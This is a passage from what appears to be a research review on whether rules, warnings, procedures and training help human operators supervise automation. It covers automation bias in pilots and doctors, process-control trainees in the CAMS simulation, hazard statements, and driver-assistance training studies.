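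Whether students caught a wrong diagnosis depended on the habit they had formed beforehand. Those who caught the last wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant evidence during the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

The rates may not transfer to other settings. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of people accepted a wrong diagnosis in one of the two early Berlin experiments and 75% in the other. If the rates differ this much between two small groups using essentially the same simulation, we can't predict the rate in a real control room from them. The Berlin researchers also warned every participant, so their results show what experience adds to a warning but not the effect of a warning alone.

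### People who know the job

The second prediction was that the form of guidance matters differently for trained operators, and students with a few hours' practice are not trained operators. Kathleen Mosier, Skitka's main collaborator, led a companion study in which professional pilots flew a NASA simulator in two-person crews. Skitka mentions it as further evidence that automation bias persists when a second person is present, but she claims a benefit from naming the errors only for the students. Mosier's study had no solo pilots for comparison, and the persistence of the bias doesn't show whether any instruction weakened it. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that a briefing which helped students also helps airline crews.

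Other research shows that professional knowledge does not protect people from bad advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the wings or tail of a simulated aircraft. The pilots made more correct decisions with accurate advice than without an aid, but did worse with inaccurate advice, mostly because they followed it even though they could feel that the aircraft was behaving differently. Inaccurate advice did more harm when the aid recommended what to do than when it only identified where the ice was.

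Experience does seem to help in radiology, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

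None of these studies varied the instructions, so they don't test the prediction about trained operators. The results for pilots and radiologists do rule out the simple claim that someone who knows the job well will notice bad advice without any guidance.

### Can instructions prevent automation bias?

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is right if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people followed bad advice even after a warning or an earlier failure of the aid. But guidance can still reduce errors enough to be worthwhile. In Skitka's experiment, an instruction with an explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with permission to check. In an experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, published in the same year as the review, one experience of failure cut them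 by more than three quarters.

The same review found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. All of these simulator experiments deliberately created that condition. Skitka's students had to work the joystick, and the Berlin students had to record a reading every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random. People with nothing to do but monitor might be more likely to follow an instruction to verify, but they would then run into Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention. The experiments show how well instructions work when the operator is busy, which is also when Wegner's theory predicts a ban is most likely to backfire.

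### Doctors with wrong AI advice

Recent trials with doctors are closer to how people now use AI, and their participants have had far more preparation than a five-minute briefing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025, for which researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what AI language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

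Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with correct ones. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The flawed advice also reduced the share of cases in which the doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

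The course evidently did not make doctors immune to bad advice. The experiment cannot show whether it helped at all, because every doctor had taken it. The 14-point gap also overstates the harm from automation bias, since the comparison group had correct recommendations for all six cases and part of its lead may come from that help. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. However, the score averages flawed and sound cases together, so the effect on the three flawed cases alone was probably larger.

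*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a second trial, which tested a remedy. In it, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a later version of ChatGPT, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, with each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers had derived from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

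This remedy marks which advice needs a second look and requires no extra care with the rest, whereas "always verify" requires the same effort for every recommendation. The trial didn't compare the two approaches, and its results can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. If the rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees a green light next to a wrong diagnosis, and doctors who have learned to rely on the light may check less than before.

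Information about a machine's typical errors can be useful even when it doesn't single out a particular case. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), people looked for mines with the help of an automatic recognition system. Those who didn't know the system's false alarm rate became more willing to report a mine when the rate was high, while those who knew the rate hardly changed. This kind of information belongs with lists of limitations because it describes the machine's errors without prohibiting anything.

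The best recent result with trained operators came from practice alone. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested 40 military aircrew in a virtual-reality fighter. While flying low over terrain, the aircrew had to judge whether statements from AI-enabled drones about a target's position were correct. Eighteen then spent 45 minutes at a computer judging 160 such statements, with feedback after each one. A day later, their error rate had fallen from 48% to 25%, while the rate for the 22 who did not practice had fallen from 51% to 43%. The trained group also answered faster, so their improved accuracy did not come from taking more time.

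These aircrew were learning a difficult spatial judgement as well as when to disbelieve a machine, and the error rate combines false statements they accepted with correct ones they rejected. Half of the drones' statements were false, which kept everyone alert to the possibility of error. A drone that was wrong once in a hundred times would be a harder test of the same training.

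## Industrial process experiments: procedures, system knowledge and error-based rules

In most of the experiments on over-reliance, an aid proposed an answer and the operator had to decide whether to believe it. Process operators often get no proposed answer when a temperature drifts or an alarm sounds, and they have to work out what has broken while keeping everything else within limits. In the most relevant experiment, trainee chemical operators were given short rules aimed at typical errors. The rules helped them find faults but made them worse at keeping the system stable.

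### The cabin-air simulation

The trainees worked on the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), the spacecraft life-support simulation that the Berlin researchers later adapted. The original version has no automated aid, so operators diagnose faults themselves.

In the system described in Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, automatic controllers keep five variables within range: oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity. Temperature, for example, should stay between 18.5 and 23 °C, and any time outside those limits counts as an error. The variables affect one another. Letting in liquid nitrogen cools the cabin, so an operator who takes manual control without understanding such links can cause a second problem while solving the first.

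Experimenters can program up to 18 faults, including leaks, blocked valves, valves that will not close and failed controllers. The operator diagnoses the fault and orders a repair, which takes a minute. No message confirms that the diagnosis was right, so the operator has to check whether the fault has gone. The hardest faults disable both the repair menu and the control for the affected variable. If the cooler fails this way, the operator has to think of cooling the cabin with nitrogen instead.

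Operators also have two less important tasks. They must click on every alarm as soon as it appears and record the oxygen tank level every three minutes without a reminder. Robert Hockey, one of the simulation's designers, had argued that people under strain usually keep up their main task and neglect smaller ones. An experiment that measured only the main task could therefore fail to detect that a demanding form of guidance had worsened performance on the others.

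### Six rules on top of the procedures

For *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues (2008) recruited 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, aged 16 to 22. Everyone had about four hours of training in procedures for diagnosing faults and stabilising the system, and could consult a written fault-finding guide throughout. Nineteen spent 25 minutes of the training on six short rules, while the other 20 spent that time hearing how the European space programme selects astronauts.

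The researchers had derived the rules from an analysis of the operator's tasks and of errors that people made in earlier CAMS studies, and each rule was meant to prevent a typical error. A week later the trainees faced three faults they had practised, three new faults of the same general kind, and two of the complex faults that nobody could repair. Trainees with the rules were reminded of them by a card beside the screen, three posters and a six-square-metre projection on the wall.

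None of the six rules appears to have been a prohibition. One was an error warning, "Beware confusing one fault state with another!", and another was a positive instruction, "Take action even if the situation is unfamiliar!" The other four were probably positive instructions too, judging by the questionnaire the researchers used to check whether trainees had adopted the intended habits. It asked whether trainees had followed the guide's order of steps, checked the effects of their adjustments, acted as soon as the system showed signs of becoming unstable, and thought about how its parts were related.

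The experiment therefore compares procedures alone with procedures plus a mixture of heuristic rules, one of which was a warning. It can't show how the rules would have worked without the procedures. One of the rules may even have amounted to "follow the procedure in the right order".

### Better diagnosis, worse control

| Measure | Procedures only | Procedures and six rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses, overall | 53.3% | 37.0% |
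| Wrong diagnoses, practised faults | 48.3% | 29.6% |
| Wrong diagnoses, novel faults | 58.3% | 44.4% |
| Control failures, practised faults | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Control failures, novel faults | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Control failures, complex faults | 16.3% | 21.6% |
| Missed tank readings | 16.6% | 23.7% |
| Time to respond to an alarm | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Fatigue (0 to 100) | 36.7 | 53.6 |

Each trainee had six faults to diagnose, not counting the complex ones. Trainees who were given the rules got an average of about 2.2 wrong, compared with 3.2 for those who had only procedures. A difference this large would turn up about 3% of the time if the rules had no effect. The rules helped at least as much with practised faults as with novel ones, although they were meant to help where no procedure fits. But the trainees who had only procedures got nearly half of their practised faults wrong, so they had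 more room to improve than a crew that had mastered its procedures would have.

Control failures measure how much of the time the cabin's variables were out of range. Sauer and colleagues report that the trainees with rules did significantly worse on both novel and complex faults, but the printed figures support this only for complex faults. The gap on complex faults is 5.3 percentage points (standard error about 2.1), and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. The gap on novel faults is 1.5 points (standard error about 1.4), which chance would match or exceed more than a quarter of the time. Trainees with rules also varied far more on complex faults (standard deviation 8.2, against 3.3), so a few may have done very badly while the others coped about as well as those without rules.

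The slower responses to alarms and the extra missed tank readings fell just short of statistical significance, but they are consistent with the rise in fatigue, which was significant. However, the two groups rated their mental effort almost the same (43.0 with the rules and 45.4 without), which would be surprising if the rules were tiring because they were hard to apply.

### Why the rules may have backfired

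Sauer and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted because the warning about confusing faults encouraged trainees to stop and think, while the rules for control encouraged them to act. During a fault, trainees had to do both. An employee supervising the customer-database agent would have the same difficulty with "Beware of mistaking the live database for the test copy" and "Act at once if an import stalls" if restarting the import meant approving a command on one of the two databases.

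The rules may also have differed in how specific they were. "Take action even if the situation is unfamiliar!" does not specify which action to take, whereas the warning points to a particular comparison between faults. The researchers describe a 1989 experiment by Stanley and colleagues that fits this explanation. People controlling a simulated process did better when they had one exact rule, which was to choose a setting halfway between current production and the target.

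A further reason may be that trainees with rules shifted some of their attention from watching trends to finding faults. CAMS has a history display that plots the last few minutes of each variable and helps operators keep the system stable. Trainees with rules had it open 48.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the others. They looked slightly more often at the flow meters, which help only with diagnosis, though that difference could be due to chance.

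This somewhat supports the worry that naming certain errors draws attention away from everything else. No rule mentioned alarms or tank readings, and performance on both was slightly worse. But three of the six rules were about control, which did not improve either, so naming an error is not enough to make it rarer. Operators have a recognisable moment to apply a rule when they choose a diagnosis, but not when they are keeping five variables steady, as with omission errors in Skitka's experiment.

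The unequal training complicates the results. Sauer and colleagues acknowledge that the trainees without rules might have improved if they had spent their 25 minutes practising instead of hearing about astronauts. Instructors also gave the trainees with rules extra coaching by correcting them when they misapplied the rules. Both differences may exaggerate how much the rules helped with diagnosis, but they don't explain why the trainees with rules controlled the system worse during complex faults, since both favoured those trainees.

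All the trainees were also beginners. Sauer and colleagues assume, but did not test, that experts would benefit less from such rules because they already use them without being told. This assumption goes against the prediction that prohibitions suit trained operators better than untrained ones. If it is right, experts may need short rules as little as they need detailed steps, at least when the rules are general advice such as "beware of confusing faults". They could still benefit from a ban on a specific act that they might not know is dangerous.

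### Procedures or an understanding of the system

Some researchers would rather teach operators how the system works than give them more rules. Such knowledge isn't itself a form of guidance, but Rasmussen's argument for letting operators work near known boundaries depends on it. Operators can use that freedom well only if they know what their actions will do.

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell trained 25 students and staff at the University of Hull on CAMS for about six hours. Thirteen learned to follow the procedures in the fault-finding guide. If they asked how the subsystems affected each other, the instructor told them that following the procedures was the most efficient way to manage the system. The other twelve had the same guide but learned to act on their understanding of a fault's causes. They had to predict its symptoms and explain what they saw, and the instructor challenged them when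 their explanations didn't fit.

Seventeen people completed tests both right after training and eight months later. In the first test, those who had learned how the system worked scored 2.6 out of 6 for knowledge, against 0.7 for those trained on procedures. Their control failures averaged 3.7% over both tests, against 4.6% for the procedure group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the experiment had at best about a 50% chance of detecting a real effect.

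The researchers also noticed that people who understood the system better sometimes used that knowledge badly, switching more subsystems to manual than they could manage and stepping in without good reason. In the first test they made 0.59 manual adjustments a minute, compared with 0.25 in the procedure group, although the difference wasn't statistically reliable. The researchers suspected overconfidence but had not measured it. This complicates the case for replacing steps with a few limits and letting operators use their judgement, because more freedom to act also gives them more chances to interfere with automation that is working.

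People trained on procedures slowed down more after eight months without practice. They took 131 seconds to identify a fault, up from 92, while those trained on the system took 113 seconds, up from 109. Both groups stayed about as accurate as before, so the procedure group may have spent the extra time looking things up in the guide. The extra 40 seconds or so may not matter in a slow process, but it could in a fast one, and operators seldom get to practise on real emergencies.

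*Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007) reports a clearer advantage for understanding the system. Two groups again had six hours of training, one in system knowledge and one in procedures, and then ran CAMS for three hours with loud noise during the middle hour. The system-knowledge group was better at the main task of controlling the process, especially with complex and less familiar faults. The procedures group did better on lower-priority tasks that they had to plan or remember for themselves, and noise disturbed them less.

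These results probably come from the same experiment. The 2000 article covers only the quiet first hour of a three-hour session that also had noise in the middle, and the researchers mention in it that they were publishing the effects of noise separately. If the experiment is the same, the clearer result comes from the whole session, and the two articles don't confirm each other. Hockey and colleagues concluded that training for safety-critical work should teach people to use both procedures and system knowledge.

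An earlier experiment found less benefit from knowledge. Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, used PLANT, a simulated production process that exists only for research, so nobody could already have been trained to operate it. All participants received minimal instructions. One group received nothing more, one also received guidelines for operation, one an account of how the process behaves, and one both. The guidelines made control steadier. Neither addition affected how much people produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures, even though a written test confirmed that the groups had learned different things.

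In her doctoral thesis, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, which seems to describe the same experiment, Morris (1983) recommended putting effort into good procedures, being selective about theory, and helping operators use the knowledge they already have. The last point may explain why the Hull students gained more from understanding than the PLANT participants did. Someone who knows a principle well enough to pass a written test may still not think of it when a valve sticks, but the Hull instructors made people predict and explain real faults for hours.

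Other studies don't settle the disagreement. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell cite work from the 1970s in which people taught procedures did at least as well as people taught principles, even on novel faults. But in a 1988 study by Patrick and Haines, people trained on rules of thumb for diagnosis did worse on novel faults than people who heard a "technical story" about how the components worked. The two groups did equally well on familiar faults.

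### Drilling the steps or learning from mistakes

How people practise can matter as much as what the guidance contains. In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues (2010) gave 40 Swiss students five hours of training on CAMS and tested them three times over the next six weeks. The group that drilled the steps for each fault diagnosed familiar faults best. Another group practised shifting attention between control and diagnosis, and instructors paused the simulation at random to ask what was happening and what would happen next. This training helped with novel faults and might also reduce the "looking-but-not-seeing" that the Berlin researchers found.

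Trainees can also learn about errors by making them. In error training, instructors give little help, encourage trainees to experiment and treat their mistakes as useful feedback. A 2008 meta-analysis by Keith and Frese found an average advantage of 0.44 standard deviations for this approach, and a larger one when trainees had to adapt what they had learned to new problems.

Error training worked less well on a simulated industrial process. Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues (2011), in *The interaction of drill and practice and error training with individual differences*, trained 38 people for five hours, either by drill or by error training, and tested them nine weeks later on familiar and unfamiliar faults. High-ability trainees benefited more from drill, and low-ability trainees benefited equally from both. This is surprising because earlier studies had found that able people do best with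 little structure. The result counts against the assumption that capable operators are better off without detailed steps, but dividing 38 people by both method and ability leaves very small groups.

### Warnings inside a written procedure

An organisation can combine steps and warnings by putting each warning in the procedure at the step where it applies. Industrial procedures do this with hazard statements, which name a danger and give a way to avoid it, such as "Hot surface: let the pipe cool before opening the valve." Unlike an error warning, a hazard statement does not have to mention a mistake.

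Camille Peres and colleagues at Texas A&M University tested whether people are more likely to take a precaution when the hazard statement has an alert icon, a box around it or highlighting, which are the usual ways of making it stand out. *The Impact of Hazard Statement Design Elements in Procedures* (2021) reports a laboratory study and a realistic simulation, with participants who included both laboratory volunteers and industrial workers. None of the design elements made people more likely to take the precaution. Statements with the icon did worse in both studies, and adding more design elements did not help.

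The first study was meant only to test the method for the second. According to Texas A&M's *Use of alert icons shown to worsen worker adherence to hazard statements*, the result surprised Peres enough that she wanted much more data before presenting it. She has since replicated it, but has called for other teams to replicate it with other kinds of procedure. Nobody has established why the icon worsens adherence. Perhaps people following numbered steps assume anything marked with a triangle is general safety material and skip to the next number.

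A related report, *Symbol Designs And Signal Words* by Peres, Thomas and Tharpe, suggests that standard signal words don't help much either. Few workers gave the correct definitions when asked what "caution" and "warning" mean in a procedure. In a separate study, it made no difference whether the symbol showed the hazard, its consequence or the precaution.

These studies suggest that a company can't fix a weak rule by making it more conspicuous. They compared only ways of presenting a statement, so they don't show that hazard statements are useless. If the customer-database company wants employees to check for a backup before approving a deletion, a yellow triangle beside the rule may do nothing or make things worse. Making the check a numbered step seems more promising, but these experiments did not test that.

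### Paper, screens and AI advice

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of delivering guidance to control-room operators. Four equal groups, 92 people in total, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and they had an hour of training. The first group had paper procedures and unprioritised alarms. The second had paper procedures and colour-coded alarm priorities. The third had the same priorities and the same kind of procedures on a screen. The fourth had everything the third had, plus an AI system that recommended actions.

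The people with paper procedures and prioritised alarms rated their procedures slightly higher than the other groups did. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* compared 46 people using paper or a screen and found that those with paper also had slightly better situational awareness, meaning they knew more about what was happening and what would happen next. The 46 people were probably two of the same four groups, and the differences were small, so these results give little reason to prefer either medium. The content of the procedures caused more obvious trouble, because some steps didn't say how long to wait after an adjustment and people under time pressure were tempted to act again too soon.

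Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* that the AI system's advice could improve performance and reduce workload, but that people who depended on it too much might lose track of the process. Many participants still preferred the written procedures, as Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. Some used the AI only when they had no time to work through the steps. Others tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The researchers recommend letting operators judge the situation first and see the AI's suggestions only if they ask for them.

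In the experiment's hardest scenario (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025, *Managing the unexpected*), a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague made repairs. The supervisor told them to concentrate solely on the reactor alarm, which in effect forbade them to deal with the others. Amazu and colleagues observed that no participant managed to focus on that alarm alone.

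The observation comes from the researchers' notes, and every group received the instruction, so it may still have reduced how often people responded to other alarms. Licensed operators might also have trusted the supervisor more than students did. But repeating a rule is unlikely to be enough to make people ignore alarms that keep sounding in front of them. The company could silence the less important alarms during such an emergency to make the rule easier to follow.

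Changing the equipment is also the better remedy for slips, where people know the right action but do something else by accident. One participant in the same experiment meant to close a window on the screen but pressed the emergency shutdown instead, because both buttons were blue. A ban on unnecessary shutdowns would not have helped, because the participant did not intend to shut anything down.

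## Driving experiments: lists of system limits against a statement of the driver's role

Partial driving automation steers a car within its lane and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when the system can't handle a situation. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a British government review, found that people pay less attention when using such systems than when driving by hand.

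Few of these drivers have any training in supervising a machine, and most learn by trial and error, according to *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025). The usual guidance is a limitation list in the owner's manual, which includes conditions such as heavy rain and faded lane markings. Researchers have compared such lists with a role statement, which says that the driver is responsible and must keep watching no matter what the car is doing. Neither form is a prohibition or a procedure, but the comparison is relevant to prohibitions and procedures because it tests whether people supervise better when they know which failures to expect.

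### What drivers gain from knowing the limits

Some evidence supports lists of system limits. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, describes a simulator study of adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance. Drivers who knew that it does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when approaching one.

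Drivers tend to forget limits they never experience, and even a driver who has just heard about a limit may not act on it. In a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, drivers received classroom teaching about the system's limits and reminders to keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 30% still hit a stationary inflatable car. Interviews suggested that many had expected the system to deal with it.

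DeGuzman also surveyed 102 owners of cars with cruise control or lane keeping of this kind and 262 drivers who had never used either. The owners understood the limits no better than the inexperienced drivers did. Among the inexperienced drivers, knowledge of the limits was related to trust in the systems, and those who trusted the systems more said they would be more likely to text, eat or do other things at the wheel. Among owners, knowledge was related neither to trust nor to these other activities. Only 43 owners answered the questions about other activities, so the survey could easily have missed a modest link.

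### Forty-one limits or two crashes

In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) tested the two forms of guidance on 61 drivers over video calls. ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems. Each driver watched one of two videos, both about eight minutes long. The limitation video covered 20 situations in which cruise control may fail and 21 in which lane keeping may fail, with a still picture of each. The role video covered only two situations and showed each one twice. A driver looking at a phone crashed the first time, and the same driver, now watching the road, took over in time the second.

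The participants also watched 16 dashcam clips, eight of which required a takeover, and said what they would do in each if the systems were on. They did this before the video, immediately after it, and again at least four weeks later.

A count of correct takeovers would have been misleading, because someone who took over in every clip would get all eight right without having learned anything. The researchers therefore used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart (sensitivity) from a general readiness to intervene (bias). Suppose one driver takes over in six of the eight clips that require it and two of the eight that don't, while another takes over in seven and four. The second driver catches one more failure but has slightly lower sensitivity (1.15 against 1.35), because they also take over in two more clips that don't require it.

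The limitation video changed people's response bias. Straight after watching it, they were more inclined than the other group to take over, whether or not the clip required it, and to say that the systems would fail. They also trusted the systems less in clips where the systems would have worked. The differences in bias had disappeared by the follow-up session. The two groups did not differ in sensitivity, in knowledge of the limits or in how much they intended to rely on the systems.

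Among participants with no experience of the systems, 44% of those who saw the list were less interested in using them afterwards, compared with 13% in every other group, though DeGuzman's tests found no reliable link between the video and interest. In an interview, one participant described the systems' limits as "just a big list of" situations in which not to use them, and asked what the point was. This participant evidently took the limits as prohibitions, although the video only described where the systems may fail.

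Two others who saw the list took it as permission, saying they would feel more comfortable doing something else at the wheel in situations where the system should work. One compared these to a green light. The customer-database rule about backups could be taken the same way. The role video didn't rule out this reaction either. Across both groups, nine of the 62 people interviewed expected to do more non-driving activities after the training, some because the car would do part of the work.

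### The same comparison at the wheel

People may act differently in a car than they say they would when shown a dashcam clip, so DeGuzman repeated the comparison in a driving simulator with 40 drivers. Thirteen saw a video about the system's limits, 13 saw one about the driver's role, and 14 saw neither. All could earn a supposed bonus partly by searching for phrases on a tablet beside the wheel, which gave them a reason to look away from the road.

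Every car also had an attention monitor that showed a red eye when the driver had looked away from the road for three seconds and beeped after four. The monitor came close to enforcing a ban on long glances, although it missed about 39% of the glances that should have triggered the red eye. The experiment therefore measured what each video added to the monitor's effect.

Each driver met eight events. In four, another car moved into the driver's lane, for example to get past a slow truck. Both videos had covered this kind of event. In the other four, traffic ahead braked, for example behind a tractor, which neither video had covered. In half of the events of each kind, the automation could slow the car in time, and in the rest the driver had to act to avoid a collision.

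| Measure | Role statement compared with no video | Role statement compared with limitation list |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the tablet of 3 s or more, before any sign of trouble | 75% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Glances at the tablet of 3 s or more, after the first signs | 84% fewer | No reliable difference |
| Time of takeover | Earlier | Earlier |
| Acting or getting ready to act early, covered events | Odds 4.7 times as high | No reliable difference |
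| Acting or getting ready to act early, uncovered events | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Whether the driver took over at all | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Smallest gap to the car ahead | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Drivers who saw the limitation list did no better than drivers who saw no video on any measure of attention or takeover, even in the lane-change events, which the list had named. Drivers who saw the list used the tablet 29% more often during those events than during the braking events. Drivers who saw no video used it 20% more often, while the role group showed no such increase. Hearing about a failure as one item in a long list apparently did not prepare people to deal with it.

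The evidence for the role statement's benefits is limited. The 65% reduction in long glances compared with the list has a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 87%, so the real effect could be tiny. The smallest gap to the car ahead, the study's overall measure of safety, did not improve. The 16 collisions were too few to compare the groups.

*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), the journal version of the study, also reports a different takeover result. It covers 47 drivers and is apparently the same experiment with seven more people. In the thesis, the role group took over earlier than both other groups, but in the article DeGuzman reports that the role group and the group without a video both took over faster than the list group. In the larger sample, the list may have slowed drivers down, and there is little sign that the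 role statement sped them up. Perhaps drivers who had just seen dozens of limits took a moment to work out whether one of them applied. The fall in long glances appeared in both versions, at least while there was no sign of trouble.

### Was it the role statement that helped?

Besides stating the driver's role, the role video gave a vivid warning about a specific error by showing a driver looking at a phone and crashing. The most consistent benefit in the simulator was a reduction in looking away, the same behaviour the crash scenes warned against. The result therefore supports naming one error at least as much as it supports telling people that they are responsible. Testing a video with the role statement but no crashes would help to separate the two effects.

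The videos also differed in style. The role video had moving scenes and a view of the driver's face, while the limitation video had still pictures. DeGuzman acknowledges that people may have found the limitation video less engaging and taken in less of it.

The practice drive may also have made the list seem less useful than it was. Before the main test, all the drivers, including those who saw no video, met two cars that braked suddenly, and the automation could not stop in time for one of them. In the Berlin experiments, people learned more from a single failure during practice than from a warning. If the same happened here, the drivers who saw no video already knew from experience that the car might not stop, so they had less to learn from the list.

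Lists did better in a small study of new drivers, which also tested hazard-perception training. This training teaches people to notice early signs of danger, such as a place where a pedestrian could step out. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles* (Level 2 means partial automation) reports a simulator experiment with 32 people who had held a licence for less than a year. Of the four groups of eight, one learned the system's limits, one had hazard-perception training, one had both, and one learned only how to operate the system.

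Drivers trained on both system limits and hazards took over before the danger developed more often than drivers who learned only the controls, and they kept a larger gap from the car ahead. Training on limits alone increased the gap only when the hazard had a single, simple cue. Drivers with hazard training alone took over early less often than those who learned only the controls.

This last result is odd, and with eight people per group it may not hold up. The hazard training came from research on driving without automation, so the drivers who took it may have been good at spotting trouble but had no reason to think the car couldn't handle it. If so, drivers need to know both that something is about to go wrong and that the car won't deal with it, and a list of system limits teaches them only the second.

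Length may also matter. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used these systems. Some read extracts from owner's manuals, some read a short illustrated summary of how the systems work and where they fail, and some practised in a simulator. The summary produced the best understanding of the limits. On real roads, people who had read it switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manual extracts, and cruise control 1.45 times as often.

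The researchers count this as safer use, which is debatable because switching a system on more often is not the same as supervising it well. But the result suggests that a short list need not discourage use as the 41 limits seem to have done. A reminder of the driver's role may also help. In a simulator study by Zheng and colleagues that DeGuzman describes, drivers who learned about both their responsibilities and the limits used cruise control more than drivers who learned only about the limits.

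### Adding warnings about the driver's own mistakes

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, funded a more direct test of error warnings. In *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and showed all of them a video on how to operate three driver-assistance systems and where each one fails. The first group received no other training. The second was also told about mistakes drivers make, such as trusting the system too much, losing track of the traffic and assuming it is safe to use a phone. The third took a knowledge test before the video and received corrections to their answers.

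All three groups then drove through short scenarios in a simulator, with instructions to switch a system off when they thought it had reached its limits. This instruction made the list of limitations much like a set of prohibitions, such as "Do not use cruise control in a dark tunnel." The experiment shows how often people followed the instruction, but it can't show how well such prohibitions work compared with other guidance, because every group had the same instruction.

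| Situation | Correct action | Drivers who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | Switch off cruise control | 98% |
| Lower speed limit | Slow the car | 92% |
| Sharp curve | Switch off cruise control | 73% |
| Faded lane lines | Switch off lane keeping | 48% |
| Dark tunnel | Switch off cruise control | 43% |

Drivers did well in situations that require action in any car, such as slowing for traffic or a new speed limit. They did badly in the tunnel and on the road with faded lines, where someone driving by hand would have carried on as before. The simulated systems also kept working normally in all these situations, so drivers who left them on saw nothing go wrong. Whatever the reason, more than half ignored or forgot a system limit they had learned about within the previous hour or so, even though the test consisted of looking for such limits. A company that bans an act under certain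 conditions can expect similar lapses if those conditions don't stand out.

The warnings about drivers' mistakes did not improve these decisions. All three groups chose correctly 68% to 72% of the time, and drivers who switched a system off after reaching a limit took about ten seconds on average. Skitka's warning may have helped a little more because it concerned errors that students could make with each order from the aid, whereas "do not trust the system too much" gives a driver no specific action to take at a tunnel entrance.

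The warned group did steer more steadily, with lane position varying about 15% less than in the group with the basic video. This result was borderline, and the analysis treated more than 300 drives by 60 people as if each came from a different person, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Correcting people's answers on the knowledge test improved knowledge the most, raising scores for cruise control by 29 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 in the other groups. Some of that gain must come from seeing the same questions again after learning the answers, and it did not lead to better decisions while driving.

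In a second experiment with another 60 people, Zhang, Kim and Brennan varied how they delivered the training. Half the participants learned from a video and half in a real car. Within each half, some only watched and others practised or answered questions. Training in the car improved knowledge more than the video did. But no form of training reliably improved decisions about when to switch a system off, so the weak results of the first experiment probably weren't caused by its use of video.

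### Getting drivers to look at the guidance

Guidance also has to reach people who aren't required to read it. In a study for the AAA Foundation, Greatbatch and colleagues examined which kinds of training drivers would choose to use. They held a workshop with experts and four focus groups with owners, then asked people to drive what they described as a prototype electric car along a 107-mile route. Training materials were available in the car, but nobody told the drivers to use them. Half the drivers could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages at set points along the route. Everyone also had a small flip-book on the passenger seat.

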